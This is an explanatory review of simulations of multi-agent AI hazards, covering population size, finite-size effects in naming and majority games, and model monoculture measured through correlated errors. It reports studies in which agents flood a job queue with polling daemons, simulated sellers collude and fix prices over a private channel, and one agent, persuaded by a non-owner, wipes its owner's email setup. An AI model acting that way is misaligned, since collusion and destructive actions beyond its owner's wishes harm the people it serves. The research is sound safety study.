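# Population size, model mix and monoculture in simulations of AI agent hazards

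## What an agent hazard simulation is and how its population is specified

In an agent hazard simulation, researchers run several interacting AI agents in an artificial environment, such as a market, a codebase, a social network or a small town, to discover harmful outcomes. Researchers build these simulations because some dangers arise only when several agents share something, even if each agent behaves acceptably alone.

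*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026), an account of how Claude models behave in groups, gives a clear example. Researchers asked agents to manage job queues for a system with finite bandwidth. The agents, which had no other means of coordinating, quickly set up polling daemons, small background programs that repeatedly check whether a system will accept a job, in this case thirty times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

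The experiment has all the parts of a hazard simulation. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by running in a loop with instructions, memory and tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), divides the loop into planning, acting and observing the result. The underlying model is the trained language model that makes the agent's decisions. Many agents can run on copies of one model, but each agent has its own history. The environment is whatever the agents act on, here the queue and its bandwidth limit. A replicate is one complete run, which researchers repeat with the same settings and fresh randomness. The figure of 2.4 million requests comes from a single replicate.

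The flood is an emergent hazard. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for collective failures that arise from interaction and that nobody could predict from any one agent in isolation. That definition is slightly too strong for the queue, since anyone who had watched one agent start such a daemon could have guessed what many of them would do. But a test of one agent would have shown a wasteful habit and no collapse.

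### The choices that make up a population

Anthropic's researchers observe that only three things tell one agent from another: its context, the software around the model, and the model itself. Whoever designs a simulation fills in those three for every agent, then decides how many agents there are and how they can affect one another. Huang and colleagues write the whole system as a tuple,

M = ⟨N, S, A, T, O, C, U⟩,

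where N is the set of agents, S the possible states of the environment, A the actions open to the agents, T the rule by which actions change the state, O what each agent observes, C who can send messages to whom at each moment, and U the goal of each agent. The underlying model has no letter of its own. It enters through the agent's policy, a function that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns a probability for each possible action. Two agents with the same model, prompt and tools have the same policy, and they differ only through their histories and the luck of the draw.

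Anthropic does not say how many agents were in the queue run, though the number matters a good deal. A smaller, related experiment by Huang and colleagues shows why. Five agents share a server that can supply 20 teraflops of computing power per round, and each asks for between 2 and 8. If the requests total more than 20, the server multiplies each one by the square of the ratio of capacity to total demand. If all five agents ask for 8, each therefore receives 2, whereas each would have received 4 if all had asked for 4. Two agents can never overload the server, because their requests total at most 16, so a two-agent run would not reveal the problem. Three agents can overload it if they all make large requests, and eleven always will, because even their minimum requests total 22.

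The specification also includes the agents' goals and how they are worded. Huang and colleagues kept the same five agents and changed only the order of priorities in the prompt. Some agents had to put the quality of their own work first, some had to put avoiding overload first, and some received both goals without a ranking. The self-interested prompt led to the lowest efficiency, but neither of the others eliminated the overload. The evidence is thin (three repetitions of five rounds), though it suggests that a less self-interested prompt would have slowed the flooding of Anthropic's queue without stopping it.

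The share of agents on each underlying model has a less obvious effect. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide each round whether to request one unit of a supply with fixed capacity. Suppose that three agents share a capacity of one, and that each makes a request with probability 1/3 by a private random draw. At least two of them ask at once in 7 rounds out of 27 (25.9%). Following the same rule does no harm here because the draws are independent. Now suppose instead that the agents reason alike from the same record of past demand. If one concludes that the supply will be available, they all do, and they all ask.

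Mori and Johnson measured overload rates of 53.8% with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. Random draws gave 25.9% or 31.25%, depending on the set-up. They note that other settings also differed between the small-model and large-model runs. A high overload rate also does not by itself show that the agents' requests were synchronised. With a capacity of one, three agents that each independently made a request 60% of the time would cause an overload in about 65% of rounds. Distinguishing synchrony from frequent requests requires checking whether requests coincide more often than each agent's own rate would predict.

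In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that whether a mixture of models is safer depends on scarcity. Seven agents running on six small language models competed for one to six units of capacity. When there was capacity for fewer than about half of the agents, the diverse populations overloaded the system more often than the simplest identical population. With more capacity than that, diverse agents that also learned from their rewards did best. Johnson calculated the results for the identical population by assuming that its agents made independent random draws at the ideal rate. When the calculation let identical agents learn from rewards, they herded and did worst of all under scarcity. The result is good evidence that diversity can hurt, but much weaker evidence about how copies of one language model would fare when they reason from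 a common record.

The form the queue failure could take depended on the agents' tools. An agent that can submit only one job per turn of its loop cannot make thirty requests a second. The flood required the ability to start a background program, and a simulation without that tool would have looked orderly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a predecessor of the Australian report, states that a tester who rewords a prompt or adds a tool is in effect testing a different agent. Memory could increase or reduce the load on the queue, since an agent that remembers a thousand refusals might ask faster or back off. Mori and Johnson's agents saw the attendance of the last five to ten rounds, and a record that everyone reads lets similar reasoners synchronize their choices.

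The last thing to specify is the links, meaning which agents can see or contact which others. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, though its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how readily the underlying model collaborates. A forum for the queue might have led to a rota. But communication channels also create hazards. In another of Anthropic's experiments, simulated sellers with a private channel began to fix prices almost at once.

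In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) add turn order and the delay before agents see one another's output to the list, and they argue for changing such conditions one at a time. If a collective pattern shifts when a researcher makes the population less uniform and changes nothing else, uniformity was probably part of its cause. The published queue result has no such comparison. It shows a flood among agents with a certain model, goal, tool and set of links, but not which of these a designer would have to change to prevent it.

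### Simulating people and simulating AI agents

In many simulations, language-model agents stand in for people, such as voters, shoppers or the subjects of economics experiments. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, object that such agents tend to act as an "average persona" and vary less than real people do. In one of their examples, a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess, GPT-4 favored the same numbers as people did (33, 50 and 66) but chose less popular numbers far less often than people did. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 14 compared their agents with some human benchmark. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and most of those nine found less variance than among humans.

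When the agents in a simulation stand in for people, agents that are too similar misrepresent how much people differ. A stampede among such agents may be no evidence of how a real crowd would behave. Wu and colleagues advise researchers whose agents vary too little to claim only qualitative, group-level patterns, not precise proportions or individual life stories.

The assessment is different when a simulation studies AI agents themselves, as the queue experiment and Johnson's do. If a firm is going to deploy a thousand copies of one model, their tendency to converge on a few answers is a real property of the system being studied. Adding artificial variety to make the agents look more human would introduce an error.

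The evidence suggests that deployed agents are quite similar. Reid and colleagues warn that when an organization starts many instances from a single specification, one flaw can repeat identically across all of them, which has no analogue in a workforce of employees who think independently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found that nearly all of them rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Some variety remains, because the products do not all use one model, and those that share a model have different prompts and tools. Anthropic qualifies its own results in a similar way: it expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because their contexts will differ and because, presumably, they will not all be Claude.

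A single-model population, in which every agent runs on the same underlying model, may represent one company's fleet of coding agents well but an open marketplace poorly. A mixed population, with agents on two or more models, is a better starting point for the marketplace. Neither is realistic in general, so researchers have to say which deployment they are simulating.

### Finding a hazard and estimating its frequency

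Researchers run these experiments for two purposes, which call for different evidence. One is discovery, or learning that a certain failure can happen. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is an example. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the power to run commands on their own machines. In one case, someone other than the owner persuaded an agent to protect a secret, and the agent wiped its owner's local email setup to do so, although the secret remained on the mail provider's server. Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate failure rates, because one concrete counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability.

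Four of the study's six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, while the two on Claude Opus 4.6 shared another. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the model, the server, the owners or the people who happened to attack them. This doesn't weaken the study's discoveries, but it means the study can't be read as a comparison of models.

The other purpose is to estimate how often the failure occurs in a stated population under stated conditions, which requires replicates. In a pricing game with three sellers, Huang and colleagues ran each of three prompts five times and saw collusion in one, zero and three of the five runs. These runs are enough to show that sellers can collude without being instructed to, but they give only a very rough estimate of how often. If a hazard occurs in one run out of five on average, there is about a one-in-three chance that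 five runs will all miss it (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The zero may therefore mean that the second prompt prevents collusion, or it may be luck. Large populations make the problem worse, because every extra agent adds to the compute each replicate needs.

There are two kinds of error. One is a missed hazard, a harmful outcome that the real deployment would produce but the simulation does not show. This can happen because there are too few replicates or because the population cannot produce the failure, like the two agents who could never overload a server built for 20 teraflops. Running more replicates fixes only the first problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns against treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. For rare failures, it recommends deliberately stressing the system rather than repeating normal conditions many times.

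A false alarm is a harmful outcome that appears in the simulation but would not occur in the real deployment. Anthropic's flood would be a false alarm for a service that allows each customer one request a minute, but a valid warning for one that relies on customers to limit their own requests. A discovery can be genuine in the simulated population and still be a false alarm for a deployment with a different population.

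The choice of underlying model can cause a simulation to raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. Monoculture is a state in which agents behave or err alike because they share a model, or models built in similar ways. It may make agents fail at the same time more often than they would if their failures were independent. A simulation should show these joint failures if the real agents will be equally alike, but otherwise they are a false alarm. Monoculture may also hide a failure. Copies of a model that tends to wait its turn might share a queue without conflict for the whole run, which would not show what happens when a more aggressive model joins them. Anyone who designs or reads such a simulation therefore needs to know when a population built on one model produces joint failures, and when it hides failures that a different population would show.

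## How results change with the number of agents

A finite-size effect is a result that appears, vanishes or reverses as the number of agents changes. The shared server that three agents could overload but two never could is a simple example, and its threshold can be found with a little arithmetic. The threshold is much harder to find when the outcome depends on how language models respond to one another, and two studies published in August 2026 tried to measure it. Their results seem at first to conflict, because larger groups became more certain to settle on a particular choice in one study, while groups above a certain size could no longer agree in the other.

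### The naming game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses the naming game, a standard set-up for studying how conventions arise. In each round, the program draws two agents at random, and each picks one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's memory holds both words and the result from its last five encounters.

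Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to maximize its own points but no information that a wider population exists. Matching on either word earns the same number of points, so an agent does best by choosing the word its next partner is more likely to choose. Its only evidence about that choice is the five encounters it remembers. A run ends when 98% of the last 3N encounters were matches, where N is the number of agents, or after 1,000 rounds of N encounters each.

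With live models, a single round among 1,000 agents would take 2,000 model calls. Flint and colleagues avoided this because each agent remembers at most five encounters. An encounter can leave four different records, since the agent and its partner each choose one of two words, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memory states. They prompted the model once with each state, recorded the scores it gave to the two words as the next piece of text, and converted the scores into probabilities. In the simulation, an agent looks up its memory state in this table and draws a word using the probabilities listed. Using the table as a surrogate for the model let them run populations of up to a million agents, according to Quadir, who described the work for City St George's, University of London.

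The stand-in seems to work well for this game. In the preprint of the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 real answers from the model Phi-4 in each of the 64 states of a three-encounter memory. The answers differed significantly from the table in four states, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. They also ran whole populations on live models for three combinations of model and word pair, with 20 or 50 runs at each size, and the results closely matched those from the tables. But the method relies on a prompt that makes the model give its word before its reasons, so an agent that deliberates before it chooses might play differently.

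GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no preference at the start, but larger populations settled on "African" more often. They did so in 0.599 of runs with 3 agents, 0.720 with 10, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. (The preprint has 0.626 for three agents and the same figures for the rest.) Someone who tested only three agents might conclude that the choice was close to arbitrary and miss that 1,000 agents practically always settle on "African".

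With all four models and all eleven word pairs, the same word in each pair won more often as the population grew. The population size at which that word was certain to win varied widely. Two agents were enough when Llama 3.1 70B chose between "short" and "tall". When the Qwen model QwQ-32B chose between "Black" and "White", chance still affected which word won in populations of up to about 10,000 agents.

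Size could also change the direction of a bias. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A test with five agents would therefore have given the wrong direction for larger populations. Collective bias still strengthened with size when Flint and colleagues varied the payoffs, memory lengths and sampling temperatures, and when they let agents exchange short written justifications, though they could not test as many sizes with the written messages.

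### Why luck matters less in a large population

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, uses a simplified naming game to explain why the outcome becomes more certain as the number of agents grows. Each agent holds a probability for every word. A speaker draws a word from its own probabilities, and the listener shifts its probabilities a fraction α of the way toward that word. One message can therefore move the population's average by at most α/N. Over a round of N messages, the random choices partly cancel out, leaving noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The effect of a slight bias toward one word does not shrink, because it pushes the average in the same direction every time. The winning word therefore depends less on chance and more on the bias as the population grows.

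Tanaka found that when GPT-4o agents had to agree on "Dog" or "Cat", the winner varied from run to run with 8 agents but was always "Cat" with 800. Larger populations and longer messages both reduce the role of luck, while agents that change their beliefs more after each message increase it.

In an infinite population luck disappears altogether, and Flint and colleagues could write down an equation for what happens:

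dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the fraction of agents whose memory is in state k. Every encounter rewrites an agent's memory, so agents leave state k, which gives the term −x_k. The double sum is the rate at which agents enter state k. In it, x_i x_j is the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that this meeting leaves the first agent in state k. The values of P_k come from the table of choice probabilities, so solving the equation needs no further model calls.

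The population stops changing when as many agents enter each state as leave it. This happens, for instance, when every memory contains only "African" and the model then repeats "African" with certainty. Such an agreement lasts only if small deviations from it die out. According to the preprint's calculations, agreement on either word is stable for GPT-4o, and "African" wins because a population that starts with empty memories moves toward agreement on that word. For Llama, only agreement on "African" is stable. When Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, and large populations stay mixed indefinitely. So even in this game, a larger group is not always more likely to agree, though if it does agree, the winning word becomes certain as the group grows.

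### Groups that can see their own majority

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) simulated agents with no memory and no points. Each agent holds one of two opinions, labelled k and z, and half of the agents start with each. At each step the program picks one agent, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and asks which opinion it supports. Nothing in the prompt tells the agent to agree with anyone. The program also swaps the two letters at random to cancel out any bias a model has toward one of them.

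The state of the group is m, the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by N. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the group is evenly split. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the crowd. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and at very high values it always joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that tend to line up with one another.

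The critical value is β = 1, below which no majority can last. For example, if 60% of the group holds the first opinion (m = 0.2) and β is 0.5, an agent picks that opinion with probability 0.55. This is less than the opinion's current share, so the majority shrinks. At β = 1 the probability is almost exactly 0.60, and at β = 2 it is 0.69, so the majority grows.

Complete agreement takes a stronger force (a higher β). Even when the whole group agrees, each agent that updates still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number drops to one when β = (ln N)/2. De Marzo and colleagues derived this threshold more formally, by finding when ordinary random fluctuations are large enough to bring the group to unanimity. For 1,000 agents, the threshold is about 3.5. If β were only 2, the group would settle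 at a majority of about 98%, with some 20 dissenters. Unanimity would then be extremely unlikely at any given time, and the expected wait for it grows exponentially with N.

The threshold rises with group size, while β falls for most models. The critical group size is where the two meet. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, although the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. Informal human groups tend to hold together up to roughly 150 to 200 people.

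These figures come from the April 2025 preprint. *Science Advances* published the study under a slightly different title. The University of Konstanz's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, gives the same number of models (ten) and the same range of critical sizes (about 30 to about 1,000). Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, quotes De Marzo as putting the critical size for the strongest models at "over a thousand", which fits the Claude result. The one discrepancy is that the release quotes De Marzo as saying that every model followed the same law, whereas the preprint made an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

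All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and the limits do not seem to hold for newer ones. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) measured β again on six models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities at every group size tested, and DeepSeek's β stayed level at about 1.9. Itkin concludes that these three models have no critical group size. For DeepSeek, this depends on his definition, which only requires β to stay above 1. A steady β of 1.9 would preserve a majority of about 97% in a group of any size, but by the (ln N)/2 rule the group would stop reaching full agreement at about 45 agents.

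It is still unclear why β falls at all, and the evidence is mixed on whether models lose count in long lists. When De Marzo and colleagues asked models for the most frequent letter in lists of up to 501, accuracy did not drop sharply with length, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the longer lists. But when Itkin added the exact tally to GPT-4o's prompt, β no longer declined. He takes this as proof that the limit is perceptual, yet his GPT-4o agents could also identify the majority in a long list when he asked only for that. Perhaps the models can count but don't do it reliably when asked which opinion to support. If so, adding one line to a prompt could change a group's critical size, and a simulation that leaves out a vote counter the real system has would falsely predict deadlock.

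### How both findings can be true

The naming game and the majority game differ mainly in what an agent sees. In the naming game, an agent sees five past encounters, whether the population has three members or a million. It therefore behaves the same way in a given situation at every population size, and adding agents only averages out random variation. In the majority game, the prompt gets longer with every agent added, which changed how the older models behaved. Flint and colleagues draw the same distinction between their work and De Marzo's.

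The studies also measure different things. Flint and colleagues looked at which option wins, and saw a preference grow. De Marzo and colleagues shuffled the letters to remove that sort of preference and looked at whether any option wins.

Agreement means different things in the naming game and the majority game. A naming-game population counts as agreeing once 98% of recent encounters match, so about one choice in a hundred can still differ. The majority game requires every agent to agree. By the looser standard, a steady β of about 2.4 would count as agreement at any population size, and the threshold would stop rising with N. The looser standard is often the relevant one for a hazard simulation, because if 980 of 1,000 trading agents sell at once, the 20 that hold out will not prevent a crash.

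A large group's final opinion can also depend on how its members are split at the start. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) added a bias h to the formula, giving P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}, and tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to the first. When 45 of the 50 started with the second, nearly every run ended with that opinion. With "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", the group reached the same opinion from any starting split. For more than 60% of the pairs, a Gemma group could get stuck on the opinion it would not have reached from an even split.

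A group escapes such a trap only when enough agents happen to dissent in succession, which becomes less likely as the group grows. A large population therefore tends to stay in the state it starts in, whether that state arose by accident or through a stubborn minority. Flint and colleagues start every run with empty memories, so their result for GPT-4o describes a new population. According to their stability calculation, a large population that already used "White" would keep using it.

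### When more agents share the same resource

In both games, agents only have to agree. In many hazard simulations they also compete for a resource, so each added agent leaves less for the others. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a simulation in which groups of 5 to 100 agents harvest a pasture with a capacity of 100. With standard ways of prompting agents, results got worse as the group grew, and the simulation had nearly collapsed by 50 agents. Some agents calculated that they could take 50, half the pasture, and still let it regrow fully, and they gave the same answer whatever the group size. That is correct for a single harvester, but the safe amount is about 10 each for five agents and about 1 each for fifty. With a method that divides the sustainable harvest by the number of agents present, almost no agents took too much at any group size.

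Larger groups can also weaken the incentive to cooperate. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies as code, which let them run groups of up to 256. In one of their games, each contribution to a common fund doubles and is then divided equally among everyone. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy whichever combination of model and attitude earns more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low. The users could choose among three models, so the result cannot be due to the behaviour of a single model.

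*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares human and language-model groups in a guessing game where players learn only how the group as a whole is doing. Both did worse in larger groups, and the models' performance often fell further. Some people kept the same guess for an entire game, and more did so as groups grew, which left fewer players who had to adjust to one another. No language-model agent did this, and many kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the target.

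### Swarms that build software

Anthropic varied group size in a setting much closer to real work. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the game through pull requests, which took effect only once merged into the main version.

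Agents merged a smaller share of their changes as the swarms grew, and the drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The number of pairs of agents that could get in each other's way rises from 45 with ten agents to 3,160 with eighty, so it is not surprising that a habit that does little harm in a small team can keep a large one from getting work done.

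Newer models merged most of their changes even at 80 agents, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely because their agents avoided one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Merged changes alone would have suggested that all the newer models had learned to collaborate. Anthropic also tried assigning roles and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference, and the games were bad in every case.

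The swarm results are averages over three kinds of prompt and do not isolate a mechanism as cleanly as the naming game does. They do show that a size effect can be specific to one generation of models, and a limit on team size measured with Opus 4.6 would have been out of date within two releases.

### Extrapolating from one size to another

Whether a result carries over to a larger population depends on what else changes when agents are added. If each agent still sees the same amount and has the same share of resources, as in the naming game, researchers can measure its behavior once and calculate the results for other population sizes. Even then, small runs alone are a poor guide to larger ones. Researchers could not tell from GPT-4o's figures of 0.599 at 3 agents and 0.720 at 10 that the outcome is all but fixed at 100. Once a population is past its threshold, the outcome stays the same,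 so a run with 10,000 agents can substitute for one with a million. The only way to find the threshold is to try a range of sizes, as Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, recommends in Quadir's article.

If agents see more as the group grows, researchers have to measure their behavior again at each size. To learn how an agent responds to a list of 1,000 opinions, they can write the list by hand and query one agent repeatedly, without running the other 999. Itkin used this method but warns that it overestimates β in small groups.

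In a simulation, the capacity of shared resources per agent should match what the real system will have. A company that triples its agents may also triple its servers, and a simulation that triples only the agents would then exaggerate the danger.

Extrapolating from large simulations to small deployments is also risky. With 1,000 GPT-4o agents, "African" always wins, but with three, "White" wins about 40% of the time.

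Results from populations that run on one model are hardest to extend to populations that mix several. Flint and colleagues, De Marzo and colleagues and Anthropic all used the same model for every agent in a population, and their thresholds differ so much between models that no number of agents counts as large enough in general. Averaging two models' thresholds would not give the threshold for a mixture of them either. Given the words "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents on all four models had nearly the same preferences. A population that is half Qwen and half GPT-4o might settle on either word or neither, depending on how each model responds to partners that behave differently from it. Flint and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

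## What model monoculture means and how it is measured

How a mixed population behaves depends partly on how much its models actually differ. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out every field planted with the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. Decision-makers who all adopt it can make worse choices as a group, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before.

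### A small hiring example

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates privately or use an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for every firm that uses it.

Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to whichever firm hires them. Rankings contain random mistakes. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides the probability of a private ranking by 2 and that of the algorithm's ranking by 2.2. The algorithm is therefore slightly more accurate, and ranks the best candidate first 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a private ranking.

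If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates. They miss the best candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 12.4% of the time. If both rank privately, the firm that chooses second uses its own ranking to pick from the remaining candidates, and they miss the best candidate only 11.6% of the time. The combined value of the two hires averages 4.478 with the shared algorithm and 4.483 with private rankings. Yet neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm alone, because the average value of its hire would fall from 2.239 to 2.227.

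Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that with this type of ranking error, for any level of private accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that leads firms into the same trap. The loss was small in most of their numerical examples. In one, three firms got 0.551 each instead of 0.552, and in another the loss was about 4%. But they could construct cases in which it turned a net gain into a net loss. With a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing did no harm. A large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the loss from sharing, but nobody can detect that loss by testing the algorithm on its own.

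### Degrees of sharing

The two firms share everything about the algorithm, including its random mistakes. Language-model agents may share much less.

Models are most alike when they have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Even exact copies can answer differently, because a model draws its words at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about common misconceptions, where they had to pick the true answer from a pair. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.85 at a low temperature (0.3) and 0.54 at a higher one (1.0), where 1 would mean they always failed on the same questions.

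The next case is fine-tuned variants, which developers make by training one model further for different jobs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical group of five such agents that detect fraud. When criminals find a phrasing that the original model always misreads, all five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement makes the transactions look safe.

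Models from one developer may have different weights but similar training data and methods. Even models from separate developers can share much of their training data, since most learn from the public web. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) use simple classifiers to explain why shared data matters. If the data contain nobody from a small group of qualified applicants, every model trained on them may reject that group. Training again with fresh randomness will not fix this, though it may well avoid a mistake that came from the randomness of training itself.

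Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers. Errors correlated at 0.68 on average between copies of the same model and at 0.40 between different models. The correlation seems to depend on training methods as well as data. When the developers of Tulu 3 8B trained it toward preferred answers, the correlation between its copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80.

### Conformity and shared information

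Agents can also behave alike for reasons that have little to do with their models, such as conformity, where they see and follow one another. The simplest test for conformity is to run the agents separately. Begin and colleagues got their figure of 0.68 from agents that answered alone, so conformity cannot explain it. By contrast, the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' majority game would have had no reason to settle on either opinion if they could not see one another.

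Another possibility is that the agents all receive the same information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for one asset, with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the agents read generic commentary with no consistent message, 100% of their trades pushed the price toward its true value. When every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high, that share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

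All three models went wrong after reading the same comments, so switching from one to another would not have solved the problem. To isolate the effect of shared information, a researcher could keep the model the same and give each agent different comments. If the errors then stopped coinciding, the shared comments were the reason they had coincided.

These causes are hard to separate in a long simulation, so it helps to record what agents do before they see any results. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which the agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day. Whether they stayed similar depended on the market's rules, since prices, capacities and ratings all responded to the agents' actions.

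### Measuring shared errors

How often two models agree is a poor measure of monoculture, because accurate models often agree just by both being right. Two models that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, give the same answer at least 81% of the time, so researchers look at errors instead.

Suppose two models answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each model gets 30 wrong, they are both wrong on 20, and on 12 of those 20 they choose the same wrong option. Their agreement when both are wrong is 12/20, or 60%. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, their expected agreement would have been about 33%.

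The other main measure is the correlation of errors after removing what accuracy explains. Two independent models that each fail 30% of the time would both fail on about 9 questions in 100 (0.3 × 0.3), but these two both fail on 20. The correlation is

(0.20 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.52.

The correlation is zero if the models fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. More generally, researchers predict each model's chance of getting each question right, subtract that prediction from the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and correlate one model's differences with another's. In this example, the prediction is the model's overall accuracy.

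The two measures matter for different hazards. If a system breaks down when several agents fail at once, it hardly matters whether they make the same mistake. It matters a lot if the agents vote, because a correct minority can win when the wrong votes are split among different answers but can lose when they all go to the same one.

### The 350-model study

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied such measures to more than 350 models. They used existing answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and compared the models' ratings with human ratings for 450 of those pairings.

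When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rates were 42.3% and 12.7%. All pairs of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by chance.

Some of the most correlated pairs have an obvious explanation. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, and Meta built the vision model from a related text-only model. The figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Both were wrong on about 3,100 questions (about 22% of the total), and their wrong answers differed on only about four of them.

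They then checked which features of a model pair were associated with more agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.6 points more often than average pairs. More accurate models had more similar errors in all three data sets.

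Kim and colleagues also used the résumé ratings to test Kleinberg and Raghavan's prediction about hiring. Among simulated firms that used language models, those that shared one randomly chosen model were the worst at hiring the best applicants. Firms that used the latest models from several companies did best, even though those models were more correlated than a random selection, so accuracy mattered more than diversity in this case.

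### What counts as independent

These figures all depend on what independent models would have done. If 80% of wrong answers to a question about the capital of Australia are Sydney, 10% are Melbourne and 10% are Perth, two models that err independently will name the same city 66% of the time when both are wrong (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If every question had a wrong answer this common, the 60% in the worked example would not be a sign of monoculture.

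Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, turned this into a general objection, although Garg had worked on the 350-model study and Raghavan on the original theory. They reanalyzed the leaderboards with a formula from educational testing:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i).

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the formula can also account for tempting wrong answers. The models' errors were strongly correlated when all items were assumed to be equally easy, but the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative, once easiness could vary.

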